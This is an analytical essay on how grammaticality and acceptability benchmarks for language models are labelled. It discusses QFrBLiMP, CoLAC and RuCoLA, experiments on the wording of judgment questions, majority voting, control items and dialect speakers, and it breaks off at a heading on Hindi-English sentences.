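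CamemBERT-large matched none of the 63 labels, which suggests that the example is right and the definition is misleading. A preference for longer sentences would explain this score if the acceptable sentence is the one without the pronoun. The same preference would explain the model's success on islands and its 82.5% on negation, where the acceptable sentence contains an extra "ne". The evidence is indirect, and the example for the fourth kind of island doesn't fit the pattern, so someone needs to check the labels.

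The two possibilities lead to opposite conclusions:

| | Label accepts the bare preposition | Label accepts the pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| **Students' majority** | Usually preferred the bare preposition, which people use in speech | Usually followed the rule as the paper defines it |
| **Most models** | Preferred the pronoun, perhaps because of length | Preferred the bare preposition, perhaps because people use it |

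Beauchemin and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to models relying on surface patterns and failing to learn a subtle rule that is rare in their training text. But a model that had only failed to learn the rule should get about half the pairs right. Bloom-560m got 13 of 63, and ten of the eleven models in the paper's main results scored below 50%. Scores that far below chance show a consistent preference for the sentence labeled ungrammatical, which usage or sentence length could produce.

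The gap between models and people is also smaller than it looks, because the human score is based on the majority vote of twelve students. On prepositions, the more popular sentences received 528 of the 756 votes, and in ten of the 63 pairs the more popular sentence was the one labelled unacceptable. The average student therefore matched the label between 54% and 68% of the time, depending on how close the votes on those ten pairs were. Qwen2.5-72b scored 60.3%, which is within that range.

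### Word choice and deep understanding

The students also outscored the models on what the paper calls lexical semantics. Beauchemin and colleagues say these pairs require knowledge of the world and of fine differences in meaning. But they define the category as the use of a standard French term instead of an anglicism or other non-standard word. "Ancien toxicomane" and "ancien addict" both mean "former drug addict", so the right choice depends on which word the office prefers, and understanding the sentence doesn't help.

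Elsewhere in the paper, Beauchemin and colleagues acknowledge that judgments about anglicisms often concern prescriptive style rather than basic grammar. That explanation fits the results better than a lack of deep understanding does. Even after the students were trained and asked about good writing, their majority choice went against the label in 21 of the 113 pairs.

But models don't always follow everyday speech. They nearly always preferred the negation with "ne", as expected if they learned mostly from written text. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 matched 94.7% of the negation labels before its developers trained it to follow instructions, and 89.5% afterwards. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that this training damaged the model's knowledge of formal grammar, or that the training was in the wrong language. It may also have made the model favour conversational French,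 but the two scores differ by only six pairs.

### Quebec French or the French of France

A model could also lose points by following another country's usage. In the preprint, nearly all of the 77 models did better on QFrBLiMP than on the French part of MultiBLiMP, a set of minimal pairs in 106 languages. But in the conference version of *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026), most models did significantly worse on Quebec French, and the most capable showed no significant difference.

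Comparing a model's scores on MultiBLiMP and QFrBLiMP can't isolate the effect of dialect. MultiBLiMP covers at most six phenomena, and its French part has only 255 pairs. A model may do worse on QFrBLiMP because it tests islands and prepositions. Many of the other rules it tests, such as adjective agreement, are the same in Paris and Montreal.

*Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2026) tested 111 models on idioms from Quebec and from France. Of these models, 65.8% did significantly worse on the Quebec idioms, and only 9% did better on them. This makes it plausible that models also follow the usage of France where the grammar of the two varieties differs, but it doesn't prove it, because idioms are vocabulary.

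*Pluricentric linguistic justice in Quebec* describes two models of good French among Quebecers, one set largely in France and the other based on what Quebecers consider socially acceptable. It finds the existing evidence on which one ordinary Quebecers prefer "largely ambiguous". Two students who sincerely looked for the well-written sentence could have used different standards, and their votes don't record which.

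## How the wording of the question changes the answer

The twelve students who voted on QFrBLiMP chose the sentence they considered well written. They might have chosen differently if Beauchemin and colleagues had asked which sentence people say. Researchers have tested this possibility in German, Dutch, French and English by asking people different questions about the same sentences. The wording matters most for stigmatised constructions and borrowed words, where codified norms and everyday usage often differ.

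### Beautiful, good or possible German

Vogel gave questionnaires to 144 first-year students of German at the University of Bielefeld. A third rated how beautiful the German in each sentence was, a third how good it was, and a third how possible it was. The students rated each sentence on a row of seven boxes with labels at the two ends, such as "sehr gut möglich" ("highly possible") and "unmöglich" ("impossible").

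The questionnaires included four stigmatised constructions. German teachers and linguists readily recognise two as bad German: auxiliary "tun", and "weil" ("because") with main-clause word order, as in "weil er hat seinen Fuß gebrochen" instead of "weil er seinen Fuß gebrochen hat" ("because he has broken his foot"). Vogel expected the other two, the double perfect and "den" instead of "ihn" for "him", to attract less attention. Students also rated ungrammatical sentences, awkward sentences of the kind linguists mark with a question mark, and otherwise normal sentences containing English loanwords.

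Vogel converted the seven boxes to numbers from 0 to 1. These are the average ratings:

| Type of sentence | Beautiful German? | Good German? | Possible German? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | 0.811 | 0.841 | 0.928 |
| **With an anglicism** | 0.534 | 0.603 | 0.797 |
| **Awkward** | 0.278 | 0.307 | 0.422 |
| **Stigmatised construction** | 0.187 | 0.245 | 0.361 |
| **Ungrammatical** | 0.085 | 0.097 | 0.093 |

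The ungrammatical sentences were rated near the bottom of the scale, so their ratings had plenty of room to rise, but they hardly changed. The ratings were low partly because Vogel excluded 14 students who avoided the ends of the scale, all of whom had given the ungrammatical sentences an average above 0.33. He reports that including these students would have added noise but not removed the effects.

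Sentences with anglicisms gained the most from the change in wording. They were rated 0.277 below normal sentences when the question was about beauty, but only 0.131 below when it was about possibility. If a benchmark builder counted average ratings above 0.7 as acceptable, these sentences would pass as "possible German" but not as "good German".

When students judged whether sentences were possible rather than beautiful, the ratings of stigmatised constructions almost doubled, from 0.187 to 0.361. Most of this increase may have nothing to do with stigma, since ratings of awkward sentences rose by nearly as much. Students were apparently more generous in general when they judged possibility. The results for individual constructions are clearer. When students judged beauty, they rated "tun" and "weil" with main-clause order about as low as sentences with an agreement error. When they judged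 possibility, they rated all four stigmatised constructions well above the agreement errors, and the average for "weil" rose from 0.144 to 0.375.

Even so, the stigmatised constructions scored far below the normal sentences. Vogel concludes that asking whether a sentence is possible does not neutralise the stigma. He acknowledges that the written questionnaire may be partly responsible for the low scores, because it favours formal German. An experiment with recorded speech might find that the wording of the question has a larger effect.

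### Disagreement behind an average

Vogel calculated an average for each student to see whether speakers were split around the average of 0.36. When the question was about possibility, the standard deviation of these students' averages was 0.166 for awkward sentences and 0.219 for stigmatised constructions.

Standard deviations tend to shrink when ratings are close to the end of a scale, so Vogel also divided each one by its mean. The result is the coefficient of variation, and a higher value means more disagreement relative to the average rating:

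| Type of sentence | Beautiful German? | Good German? | Possible German? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Awkward** | 0.632 | 0.492 | 0.392 |
| **Stigmatised construction** | 0.734 | 0.589 | 0.610 |

Students disagreed least about awkward sentences when asked whether the sentences were possible. For stigmatised constructions, asking about possibility didn't reduce disagreement compared with asking whether the sentences were good German. Vogel thinks this is because speakers share the grammar that makes a sentence awkward, but don't all follow a taught rule to the same degree. He also thinks that asking about possibility forces students to choose between the two sides of the paradox of grammatical taboos: people use these constructions, but believe they are not proper German.

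The disagreement is surprising because the students were nearly the same age, came mostly from one region, had just left school and mostly wanted to teach German. But Vogel made these comparisons after seeing the data, and dividing by the mean gives a higher value to any construction with low ratings. The difference in standard deviations on the question about possibility is the safest finding because it involves no division.

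### The same question under two names

Schoenmakers (2023), in *Linguistic judgments in 3D*, adapted Vogel's design for Dutch. The 153 participants, whose average age was 48, were a more varied group than Vogel's students. They rated sentences from 0 to 100% for beauty, acceptability or probability, and each person was asked about only one of these, as in Vogel's study. The stigmatised constructions were "langzamer als" (literally "slower as") for "slower than", "hun" ("them") as a subject, and "doen" ("do") as an auxiliary.

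Participants gave the stigmatised constructions an average of 17% for beauty and 17% for acceptability, but 46% for probability. For probability, they rated how likely it was that a native speaker had said the sentence. They could do this by thinking about what other people say, without approving of the sentence themselves. They still thought the stigmatised versions less likely than correct versions of the same sentences, which scored 85% for probability.

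The exact wording of the question helps explain the low score for acceptability. Schoenmakers asked participants to rate how good the sentence was "as a construction of Dutch", on a scale that ended in "very good Dutch". Vogel's scale for the question about norms ended in "very good German". The wording was almost the same, but Schoenmakers called the answers acceptability judgments and Vogel called them normative judgments. Anyone who read only that Schoenmakers had collected acceptability judgments would probably not expect them to follow school rules so closely.

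Schoenmakers also tested a choice of word order that no school rule covers. In Dutch, the object can come before or after an adverb, as in "Nora gaat het museum absoluut bezoeken" and "Nora gaat absoluut het museum bezoeken" ("Nora will definitely visit the museum"). Participants gave lower ratings for beauty than for acceptability or probability, but on all three questions they preferred the object before the adverb. For this kind of sentence, a benchmark of minimal pairs would have the same labels whichever question was used.

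### Good French and suitable French

In *Good French isn't always best*, Thiberge and Hemforth (2025) studied French questions, where the form that schools teach as standard is uncommon in speech. French has several ways to ask "Where are you going?". The reference grammar they consulted treats "Où vas-tu ?", in which the verb comes before the subject, as the default, and gives the other forms only about ten lines in more than 15 pages on questions. Textbooks for French children also present "Où vas-tu ?" as standard.

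Recordings show a different pattern. Thiberge and colleagues had earlier analysed 617 questions from speech recorded in Orléans in the 1960s and around 2010. In the later recordings, fewer than 9% of questions had the verb before the subject. Speakers aged 35 to 55 left the question word in place, as in "Tu vas où ?", in about 55% of their questions, and speakers aged 15 to 25 did so in about 70%. The two groups differed in interviews with a researcher but not at family meals, where both used this form in about 70% of questions.

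In Thiberge and Hemforth's first experiment, 44 native speakers aged 19 to 80 read short dialogues that ended in a question and rated the question's general acceptability from 0 to 10. Half of the dialogues were informal, with colloquial words and spoken features such as a missing "ne", and the other half were neutral. Participants preferred "Où vas-tu ?" to both "Tu vas où ?" and "Où tu vas ?", although it is the rarest of the three in speech. The preference was stronger in the neutral dialogues and among participants over 30, but it didn't reverse in the informal dialogues.

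The instructions told participants that there were no right or wrong answers and that the researchers were interested only in their intuitions, but the school norm evidently still influenced the ratings. The instructions also defined acceptability as a combination of how understandable and how well-formed the sentence was in its context. All the questions were easy to understand, so participants may have based their ratings mainly on form.

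In the second experiment, participants heard recordings of the same dialogues. For each one, they judged whether the sentence was "good French", which the instructions explained as well-formed French, and whether it was "suitable French", meaning that "you could speak like this in this context". The researchers analysed answers from 54 people. A third experiment returned to written dialogues and replaced "Où tu vas ?" with the common form "Où est-ce que tu vas ?". The table summarises the two experiments.

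| Form | As "good French" | As "suitable French" |
|---|---|---|
| Où vas-tu ? | Highest in both experiments | Slightly below "Tu vas où ?" in the second experiment, level with it in the third |
| Tu vas où ? | Well below "Où vas-tu ?" in both | Highest in the second experiment, joint highest in the third |
| Où tu vas ? | Well below "Où vas-tu ?" | Level with "Où vas-tu ?" |
| Où est-ce que tu vas ? | Between "Où vas-tu ?" and "Tu vas où ?" | Lowest |

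The ratings for "good French" followed much the same pattern as the general acceptability ratings in the first experiment. Participants in that experiment had only one scale, so they apparently reported which form was correct and could not add that another form would suit the conversation just as well. A benchmark builder who relied on the first experiment's ratings would label "Tu vas où ?" the worse sentence of a minimal pair. On the "suitable French" scale of the second experiment, all three forms scored around 5 out of 6, so the builder would have little reason to prefer one.

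Age and formality also affected ratings in the second experiment. Participants under 30 rated "Où vas-tu ?" the least suitable form, while older participants rated it as suitable as "Où tu vas ?". Participants also rated "Où vas-tu ?" the least suitable in informal dialogues. Both age groups ranked the forms the same way on the question about good French. People of different ages seem to agree on what the norm is and differ more about where it applies. Thiberge and Hemforth suggest that working life puts pressure on people between about 30 and 60 to follow the norm, but only five participants in the first experiment were over 70, too few to show whether the pressure eases in old age.

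People can rate a sentence as suitable even if they seldom say it. In the third experiment, participants rated "Où vas-tu ?" just as suitable as "Tu vas où ?", although speakers in Orléans used the first far less often.

Participants who saw the two questions side by side may have taken the second scale as a hint that their answers should differ. Thiberge and Hemforth say they don't know whether people would answer the same way if asked only one of the questions, and they plan to test this. Vogel and Schoenmakers avoided the problem by asking each participant only one question, and still found differences.

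### Telling people to ignore school rules

Benchmark builders could tell annotators to ignore the grammar they learned at school. Thiberge and Hemforth cite an experiment by Robbins (2019) in which people rated the same sentences in the role of a professor or tutor, or while "ignoring school grammars". The ratings changed with the instructions.

An earlier experiment had a different result. According to Schoenmakers, Cowart (1997) told one group to judge sentences on any grounds except school rules and another to examine carefully whether each sentence was well-formed. The differences between sentences were the same in both groups, and Cowart concluded that people are poor at changing their criteria on purpose. The two experiments may differ because of the sentences they used. Robbins was investigating the effect of prescriptive rules, and instructions about such rules can make little difference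 to sentences that don't break any.

People also don't distinguish between all the concepts that researchers ask about. Schoenmakers reports on a Dutch survey by Bennis and Hinskens (2014), in which 1,515 people rated ten non-standard constructions on four scales. Their ratings of how good or bad, beautiful or ugly, and diligent or sloppy the Dutch was were so similar that these three scales seemed to measure one thing. Only the fourth scale, from "dialect" to "standard language", measured something different. Vogel's students likewise gave similar ratings for beauty and for good German. Replacing one word of praise with another is therefore unlikely to change a label much, but asking what people can say may change it.

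### One underlying quality or two

*In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* (Langsford, Stephens and colleagues, 2019) tested whether, when English speakers answer questions about acceptability and grammaticality differently, the two questions measure different things. The researchers asked the same people to rate some sentences for overall acceptability and others for grammatical structure alone. The instructions described an acceptable sentence as one that sounds good or natural, and a grammatical one as following the rules of English whether or not it makes sense. Participants had to pass a short quiz on the difference. The researchers recruited 324 people online and kept the answers of 189, excluding most of the others because they failed attention checks or answered too fast.

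They chose sentences for which linguists expect the two ratings to differ. Some had an agreement error that is easy to miss, as in "The key to the cabinets are on the table". Participants were more lenient towards these errors when rating acceptability. One type averaged 3.0 out of 5 for acceptability and 2.4 for grammaticality. Complicated sentences like the one about the patient, the nurse and the clinic averaged lower for acceptability (1.4) than for grammaticality (1.8). So people understood the instructions to some extent, although they rated these grammatical sentences as poor on both scales.

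Langsford and colleagues then used state-trace analysis, which plots each type of sentence on a graph with its average acceptability rating on one axis and its average grammaticality rating on the other. If both ratings depend on a single underlying quality, a type of sentence with more of that quality should never score lower on either axis, so the points should lie along a line that may bend but never turns downwards. If one type scores higher than another for acceptability but lower for grammaticality, a single quality can't explain both ratings, unless the reversal is due to chance.

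The average ratings for acceptability and grammaticality put a few types of sentence in opposite orders, though these reversals were small. Sentences with a missing verb, like the one about the doctor, the nurse and the hospital, averaged 1.8 for acceptability and 2.2 for grammaticality. One type of agreement error averaged 2.9 and 2.1, making it more acceptable but slightly less grammatical. The researchers simulated how large such reversals would be if both ratings reflected a single underlying quality. In 18% of the simulations, the reversals were larger than in the real data, which is too often to rule out a single quality.

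Even if people judge the same quality under both wordings, their ratings can shift in opposite directions, because they may use the two scales differently. Participants chose one of the two most extreme answers in 48% of their grammaticality ratings, compared with 31% of their acceptability ratings, and took slightly longer over grammaticality. Langsford and colleagues suggest that participants applied the same sense of how good a sentence is to both questions, but with more care when rating grammaticality.

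One factor was enough to fit the data, but this doesn't prove that there is only one. Langsford and colleagues caution that their 15 sentence types may have been the wrong ones to reveal a second factor. In their illustrative simulations, the method also tended to miss a second factor when the two were correlated above about 0.9.

### Why the results are compatible

Langsford and colleagues did not include stigmatised constructions. Teachers, editors and ordinary speakers would all call "The key to the cabinets are on the table" a mistake once they noticed the error, so the ratings could not reveal a conflict between a codified norm and usage. The experiment shows that people may not be able to separate grammatical structure from their overall impression of a sentence, but it doesn't show whether they can separate what is correct from what people say.

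State-trace reasoning also helps in judging how much the other experiments prove. Vogel's five sentence types rank in the same order on all three questions, so a single quality could account for the averages in his table. His evidence for more than one quality is the disagreement between students, which a graph of averages leaves out.

The French results are harder to explain with a single quality. In the third experiment, participants rated "Où est-ce que tu vas ?" above "Tu vas où ?" as good French but below it as suitable French. Researchers using state-trace analysis look for this kind of reversal. Thiberge and Hemforth did not test how many factors were needed to explain their ratings, so the reversal is only suggestive. However, it occurred in a choice between a taught form and a common one, where the other experiments suggest a reversal would occur.

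### What readers do before anyone asks

Researchers can avoid choosing a question by measuring how people read. Thiberge and Hemforth cite eye-tracking evidence that some sentences breaking a taught rule fall between grammatical and ungrammatical ones. The evidence comes from experiments on the Dutch comparative, which compared the correct "beter dan" ("better than"), the stigmatised "beter als" ("better as") and the ungrammatical "beter wie" ("better who").

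The 78 Dutch speakers in the eye-tracking experiment looked at "dan" for 308 milliseconds in total, at "als" for 427 and at "wie" for 606. The time they spent before moving on to the next part of the sentence was longer for "wie" than for "als", but did not differ clearly between "als" and "dan". Readers may therefore process the stigmatised "als" normally at first and notice the broken rule a moment later. This evidence is weak because "als" can also mean "if", so the sentence might still have continued correctly.

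The same team also had Dutch and German speakers decide as quickly as possible whether two sentences were identical. The stigmatised form slowed people down as much as the ungrammatical one did. Participants had to read whole sentences and compare their exact wording, which gave them time to notice the rule. The task therefore affects whether a stigmatised construction looks like an error, even when participants aren't asked about correctness.

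### What to ask and what to report

Benchmark builders should decide what their labels are meant to record before they write the question. "Is this sentence acceptable?" leaves that decision to the annotators, and in the French experiment they mostly chose the school norm. More specific questions are possible, though each has its own weakness:

| What the label should record | A suitable question | Remaining problem |
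|---|---|---|
| **A codified norm** | Would this sentence be correct in formal writing? | Annotators may not know the rule, so the authority's own text is a better source. |
| **A descriptive norm** | Could people you know say this in this situation? | People sometimes deny using forms that they do use, as Labov found with "anymore". |
| **What the language allows** | Is this a possible sentence, including in casual speech? | Stigma still lowers the answers, as in Vogel's experiment. |

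A question about whether people can say a sentence needs to describe a situation in which they might say it. Thiberge and Hemforth argue that experiments with isolated sentences can't establish the status of a construction, and two lines of dialogue were enough to affect their results. Adding a situation to every sentence would be expensive, so a benchmark builder could add one only for anglicisms and constructions that usage guides criticise.

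Several linguists, whose advice Schoenmakers reviews, recommend asking how natural a sentence sounds, or whether a person who said it would sound like a native speaker. These questions have the advantage of avoiding the word "grammatical", which people associate with school. Asking how likely a native speaker is to say the sentence can get a different answer, because an unusual sentence may still sound perfectly native.

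A small trial can show how much the wording matters for a particular benchmark. The builder would take a sample of sentences, ask one group whether each is good and another group whether people could say it, and compare the labels. The sample should include some clearly ungrammatical sentences as a check, because their ratings ought to stay low on both questions. If the two groups give a sentence different labels, the builder can publish both or leave the sentence out of the main score. Using separate groups is safer than showing the same people both questions on one screen, until someone has tested whether the second question influences answers to the first.

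The published description should give the exact question in its original language, the labels on the scale, any definition or example in the instructions, and any feedback during training. A summary such as "annotators judged acceptability" would fit both Schoenmakers's question about good Dutch and Thiberge and Hemforth's general scale. The description should also include the rules for removing annotators. Langsford and colleagues removed people who did not give "Him would have been fired" one of the two lowest ratings. That is a reasonable test of attention in standard English, but a similar test with a stigmatised construction would remove speakers whose judgments differ from the norm.

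## Choosing annotators and combining their votes

After choosing a question, a benchmark builder has to decide who will answer it and how to combine several answers into one label. Linguists and lay speakers judge some sentences differently, and lay speakers also disagree with each other.

### Linguists and lay speakers

Two datasets record both a linguist's label and lay speakers' judgments for the same sentences. One is the Syntactic Acceptability Dataset, which Tom Juzek released as a preview in 2024. It has 1,000 English items, half from textbooks and half from *Linguistic Inquiry*. The linguist's published label and the speakers' judgment agree on about 83% of them. For the other 170 or so, the gold label depends on whether the benchmark builder trusts the linguist or the speakers.

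The second dataset, CoLAC, is larger. For *Revisiting Acceptability Judgements*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 7,495 Chinese sentences from a textbook, a handbook and 68 journal articles. At least five native speakers of Mandarin rated each sentence on a four-step scale from "very unnatural" to "very natural", except for the textbook sentences, which speakers had rated in an earlier study. In all, 485 people took part. Each sentence has a "crowd label", based on its average rating, and a "linguist label" from the original author. Hu and colleagues use the crowd label as the gold label because they think linguists' labels reflect grammaticality and speakers' ratings reflect acceptability.

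Linguists' labels and crowd labels conflict in both directions. A linguist starred "一个人很聪明" ("A person is clever"), but the crowd accepted it. The linguist probably starred it on the view that an indefinite phrase such as "a person" can't be the subject of this kind of sentence. A lay reader could take the sentence to be about one person rather than two and find nothing wrong with it. A 2013 article treats "张三的脸稍微红红的" ("Zhangsan's face is a bit red") as grammatical, but all six raters found it unacceptable. Hu and colleagues describe the sentence as colloquial, so some raters may have objected to its style.

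In tests for a Russian benchmark, even annotators with some training often missed errors of meaning. For *RuCoLA* (2022), Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues asked 16 students of philology and linguistics to judge test sentences. The students' combined answers matched 83.6% of the labels on sentences from publications, close to the English figure. Across the whole test, they caught 80% of the sentences with errors of syntax but only 57% of those with errors of meaning. One error of meaning in the benchmark is "Ja ne ljublju kogo-libo" ("I don't love anyone"), which uses the wrong one of several Russian words for "anyone".

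Lay speakers also agree less with one another than trained judges do. In CoLAC, the average rater's judgments had an MCC of 0.651 with the crowd labels. The closest equivalent for CoLA is the average MCC of 0.852 between the linguistics students who checked it and their own majority. The two studies used different sentences and scales, so training may not explain the whole gap.

### Scoring a model on each set of labels

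Hu and colleagues scored their models only on the crowd labels, but their error analysis allows a rough estimate of what the linguists' labels would have changed. XLM-R, a multilingual model that they trained on crowd labels, had an MCC of 0.56 on 492 development sentences, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 80%. Sentences with conflicting labels made up 15% of its correct answers and 37% of its errors. For every 100 sentences, that gives roughly these numbers:

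| | Linguist and crowd agree | Linguist and crowd conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Model matches the crowd label** | 68 | 12 |
| **Model doesn't match the crowd label** | 13 | 7 |

There are only two labels, so when the model's label for a conflicting sentence differs from the crowd's, it matches the linguist's. The model's accuracy on the linguists' labels would therefore be 68 + 7, or about 75%. The table also implies that linguists and the crowd agree on about 81% of these sentences, much as they do in English.

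The five-point difference arises partly because the model was trained on thousands of crowd labels. A model trained on the linguists' labels might do better on those. However, Juzek also found that models predicted speakers' judgments considerably better than published grammatical status. Hu and colleagues suggest that sentences with conflicting labels are ambiguous and therefore harder to learn. Some labels may also conflict for theoretical reasons that a model can't infer from the sentence.

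### How RuCoLA collected its votes

RuCoLA has 13,445 sentences. Most come from publications and keep their original labels, but 3,608 are the output of translation and paraphrasing programs, so nobody had judged them before. Mikhailov and colleagues collected labels for these on Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, in six steps:

1. They admitted workers whom Toloka had certified as native speakers of Russian and ranked in the top 60% by its own rating system.
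2. Each worker judged about 30 practice sentences without pay and saw an explanation after every wrong answer. Only those who got more than 70% right could continue.
3. Workers then received pages of five sentences and marked whether each contained a violation, meaning that "one would not say or write like this". One sentence on each page was a control item, for which the researchers had already fixed the answer.
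4. The researchers paid all 1,300 workers but kept the votes of only 960, those who had answered more than half of their control items correctly. They also filtered votes by response time.
5. Each sentence received three to five votes, and the majority answer became its label.
6. Thirty students of philology and linguistics reviewed the sentences that the workers had rejected. They classified the errors and could change a label back to "acceptable".

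In the last step, the students could restore good sentences that the workers had rejected, but they did not see the bad sentences that the workers had accepted. More of the remaining mistakes are therefore likely to be among the sentences labelled acceptable.

On average, 83% of the workers' votes agreed with the winning answer, but chance agreement is high with so few voters. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, and five would average 69%.

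### What a majority vote discards

Suppose twelve people judge two sentences. All twelve accept the first, while seven accept the second and five reject it. Both sentences get the label "acceptable", and a model gets the same credit for each. The table compares this with a score based on the share of people who agreed with the model.

| Votes | Model's answer | Score under the majority label | Score by share of votes |
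|---|---|---|---|
| **12 to 0** | Acceptable | 1 | 1.00 |
| **12 to 0** | Unacceptable | 0 | 0.00 |
| **7 to 5** | Acceptable | 1 | 0.58 |
| **7 to 5** | Unacceptable | 0 | 0.42 |

Under the majority label, a model is equally wrong to reject either sentence, although five of the twelve people also rejected the second.

The label of the second sentence is also unstable, which readers can't tell from the published label alone. If exactly seven in twelve of all speakers accept the sentence, a new panel of twelve would have about a 19% chance of a majority against it and a 19% chance of a tie.

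Some benchmark builders check their labels with the same rule. In one of the two checks for *CLiMP* (2021), a Chinese benchmark of minimal pairs, annotators judged 240 pairs, and a pair counted as valid if more than half of the 16 people chose the sentence labelled acceptable, so a vote of 9 to 7 was enough. Agreement was 95.8%, but this figure excludes the construction that speakers disputed most, which the builders had already dropped because annotators matched fewer than 85% of its labels.

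A more elaborate method weights the votes so that reliable annotators have more influence, which is useful if some are careless. For RuCoLA's human test, Mikhailov and colleagues used a procedure that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It starts with a guess at the correct answers, estimates how often each annotator gets them wrong, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. The method assumes that every sentence has one correct answer, so it treats an annotator who consistently follows a minority norm as error-prone.

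### Two groups behind one average

A vote of 7 to 5 can occur because all twelve people are unsure and answer almost at random, or because seven clearly accept the sentence and five clearly reject it. In *An OT-analysis of do-support in Modern German*, Bader and Schmid report experiments in which people had to judge sentences quickly. The split over auxiliary "tun" in one of these experiments looks like the second kind.

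As Vogel describes it, participants read sentences word by word on a screen and then answered yes or no. Five of the sentences were of the type "Den teuren Schmuck tut Monika sicherlich verstecken", literally "The expensive jewellery does Monika surely hide". The participants' individual acceptance rates clustered towards the two ends of the scale, so Bader and Schmid divided them into the two groups that averaged 89% and 15%. If *g* is the share of people in the more accepting group, the overall acceptance rate is:

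$$
0.89\,g + 0.15\,(1-g)
$$

With groups of equal size, the result is 52%, which makes the sentences look borderline although most participants had a fairly firm opinion.

The majority label then depends on who is on the panel. With seven people from the accepting group and five from the rejecting group, the expected number of "yes" votes is 7 × 0.89 + 5 × 0.15, or almost exactly 7, which is a majority for "acceptable". If the group sizes are reversed, the expected number is 5.5, and the label will more often be "unacceptable". Replacing two accepting-group members with two from the rejecting group can therefore change the gold label even if no speaker has changed their mind.

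The figures of 89% and 15% make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because dividing any set of people into high and low scorers produces two groups with different averages. The two peaks in the scores are better evidence, but they don't prove that the groups have different grammars. Vogel suggests that people may respect the taboo to different degrees, or resolve its paradox differently when they have to answer yes or no. A majority label hides the split in either case.

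### When control items remove one side

Control items are meant to catch people who click without reading. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) applied them strictly, counting a participant's answers only if both of two control items were right. Someone choosing at random would still pass both a quarter of the time. The participants agreed with 94.6% of the benchmark's labels.

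A control item works as intended only if every careful speaker gives the same answer. Suppose a German benchmark had two control items with auxiliary "tun", both with the fixed answer "unacceptable", and 100 participants divided equally between Bader and Schmid's two groups. If each answer is independent:

| Group | Before the filter | Chance of passing both items | Expected to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
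| **Accepts 89%** | 50 | 0.11 × 0.11 = 1% | fewer than 1 |
| **Accepts 15%** | 50 | 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% | 36 |

Participants would accept further "tun" sentences 52% of the time before the filter and about 16% of the time afterwards. The majority vote would then seem to confirm the label that the researchers wrote into the control items. But the excluded people may have read every sentence carefully. According to *An OT analysis of do-support across varieties of German*, virtually all varieties of German use "tun" as an auxiliary.

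The risk was smaller in RuCoLA because the sentences came from machines. The instructions give "It is my family my family" as an example of an error, and that is unlikely to be normal in anyone's dialect. The 50% threshold on the control items was also low. The practice test was stricter, since a worker needed at least 22 correct answers out of 30. Fewer than one in 100 people answering at random would reach that score, but a careful speaker who accepted nine forms that the researchers considered errors would fail too.

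Annotators who aren't reading the sentences will get all kinds of control items wrong, including ordinary sentences that everyone accepts, while those with a different grammar will get the same construction wrong each time and the rest right. Researchers can therefore look at the pattern of wrong answers before excluding anyone. They can also avoid confusing the two groups by using scrambled sentences such as "Man the came in" and plainly good ones as controls. Publishing the control items, with the number of people excluded by each, would let others check whether the filter had favoured one variety.

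### One label or all the votes

Researchers who build language datasets increasingly treat disagreement between annotators as information and call it human label variation. Kodali, Goel and colleagues (*From Human Judgements to Predictive Models*, 2024) connect this approach with tasks such as detecting hate speech, where people disagree for understandable reasons. They argue that keeping the differences helps researchers build models that can handle a wider range of perceptions.

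The best reason to publish all the votes behind a grammaticality benchmark is that other researchers can't recover them from the labels. With the votes, one researcher can apply a simple majority, another can keep only sentences on which 90% of people agree, and a third can look for groups of voters who judge alike. Finding groups requires an anonymous code for each voter, because the totals don't show whether the five people who rejected one sentence also rejected the next. Published votes can also help explain a model's errors. In CoLAC, Hu and colleagues found that XLM-R's confidence in the correct label was slightly lower where raters disagreed more. The researchers kept the disputed sentences because borderline cases exist in real life too.

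One reason to use a single label is that accuracy and MCC require one, and readers can compare two models more easily on one number. Another is that a few votes can't reliably show whether speakers disagree. A 2-to-1 vote may mean that speakers are divided about the sentence, or that one of the three annotators clicked the wrong button. With three to five votes per sentence, as in RuCoLA, much of the apparent variation will be chance, and a model trained to reproduce it would partly be learning noise.

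Some questions also have answers that don't depend on a vote, such as whether "mangé" or "manger" is the right spelling, or whether a sentence lacks a verb.

None of this is a good reason to withhold the votes, which a builder can publish alongside a single label for the main score with little extra work. The single label is easiest to defend where nearly everyone agrees or where the benchmark openly tests a codified norm. For a construction like auxiliary "tun", a score based on one label mostly shows which group's judgments the model matches.

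### Speakers of non-standard varieties

Many benchmarks leave out dialect sentences. Hu and colleagues removed them from CoLAC, and Abdi, Brouwer and colleagues also excluded them from *Dutch CoLA*, a student project at the University of Groningen. Under the *Dutch CoLA* guidelines, contributors must skip any example that its source marks as dialectal, colloquial or otherwise not standard Dutch, as well as any marked "%", which linguists use when speakers disagree about a sentence.

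Leaving these sentences out avoids labelling a dialect form as an error, but the benchmark then can't show whether a model knows that some Dutch speakers use the form. A high score is evidence only about standard Dutch, even though the benchmark's name refers to the language as a whole.

RuCoLA includes non-standard forms. Its sentences from publications include 1,444 from practice material for Russia's school-leaving exam, and 63% of these are labelled unacceptable. The exam material supplies more than a third of the unacceptable sentences in that part of the benchmark, including one with "ikhnie", a colloquial word for "their" that many Russians use and teachers correct. A speaker who accepts the sentence because they use the word is marked wrong, and so is a model that learned the word from such speakers. The label reflects a codified norm, but it counts towards the same score as labels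 from syntax textbooks.

Asking speakers to vote doesn't necessarily help, because speakers of a regional variety will usually be a minority in a national panel. The majority label will then go against them on every construction that only they use. Mikhailov and colleagues note a concern in the literature that lay judgments depend on a person's exposure to "ungrammatical language use". But whether that language is ungrammatical is sometimes disputed. "Cars are sure expensive anymore", for example, follows the ordinary grammar that people in Philadelphia grow up hearing.

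Benchmark builders can ask annotators where they grew up and which varieties they speak, then report the votes separately. If speakers from one place consistently accept a construction that others reject, each community can have its own label. This would satisfy Labov's rule for disputed sentences. But it requires enough voters from each community, and even a separate vote can miss a form that people use, as the Philadelphians who denied using "anymore" show.

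### Hindi-English sentences

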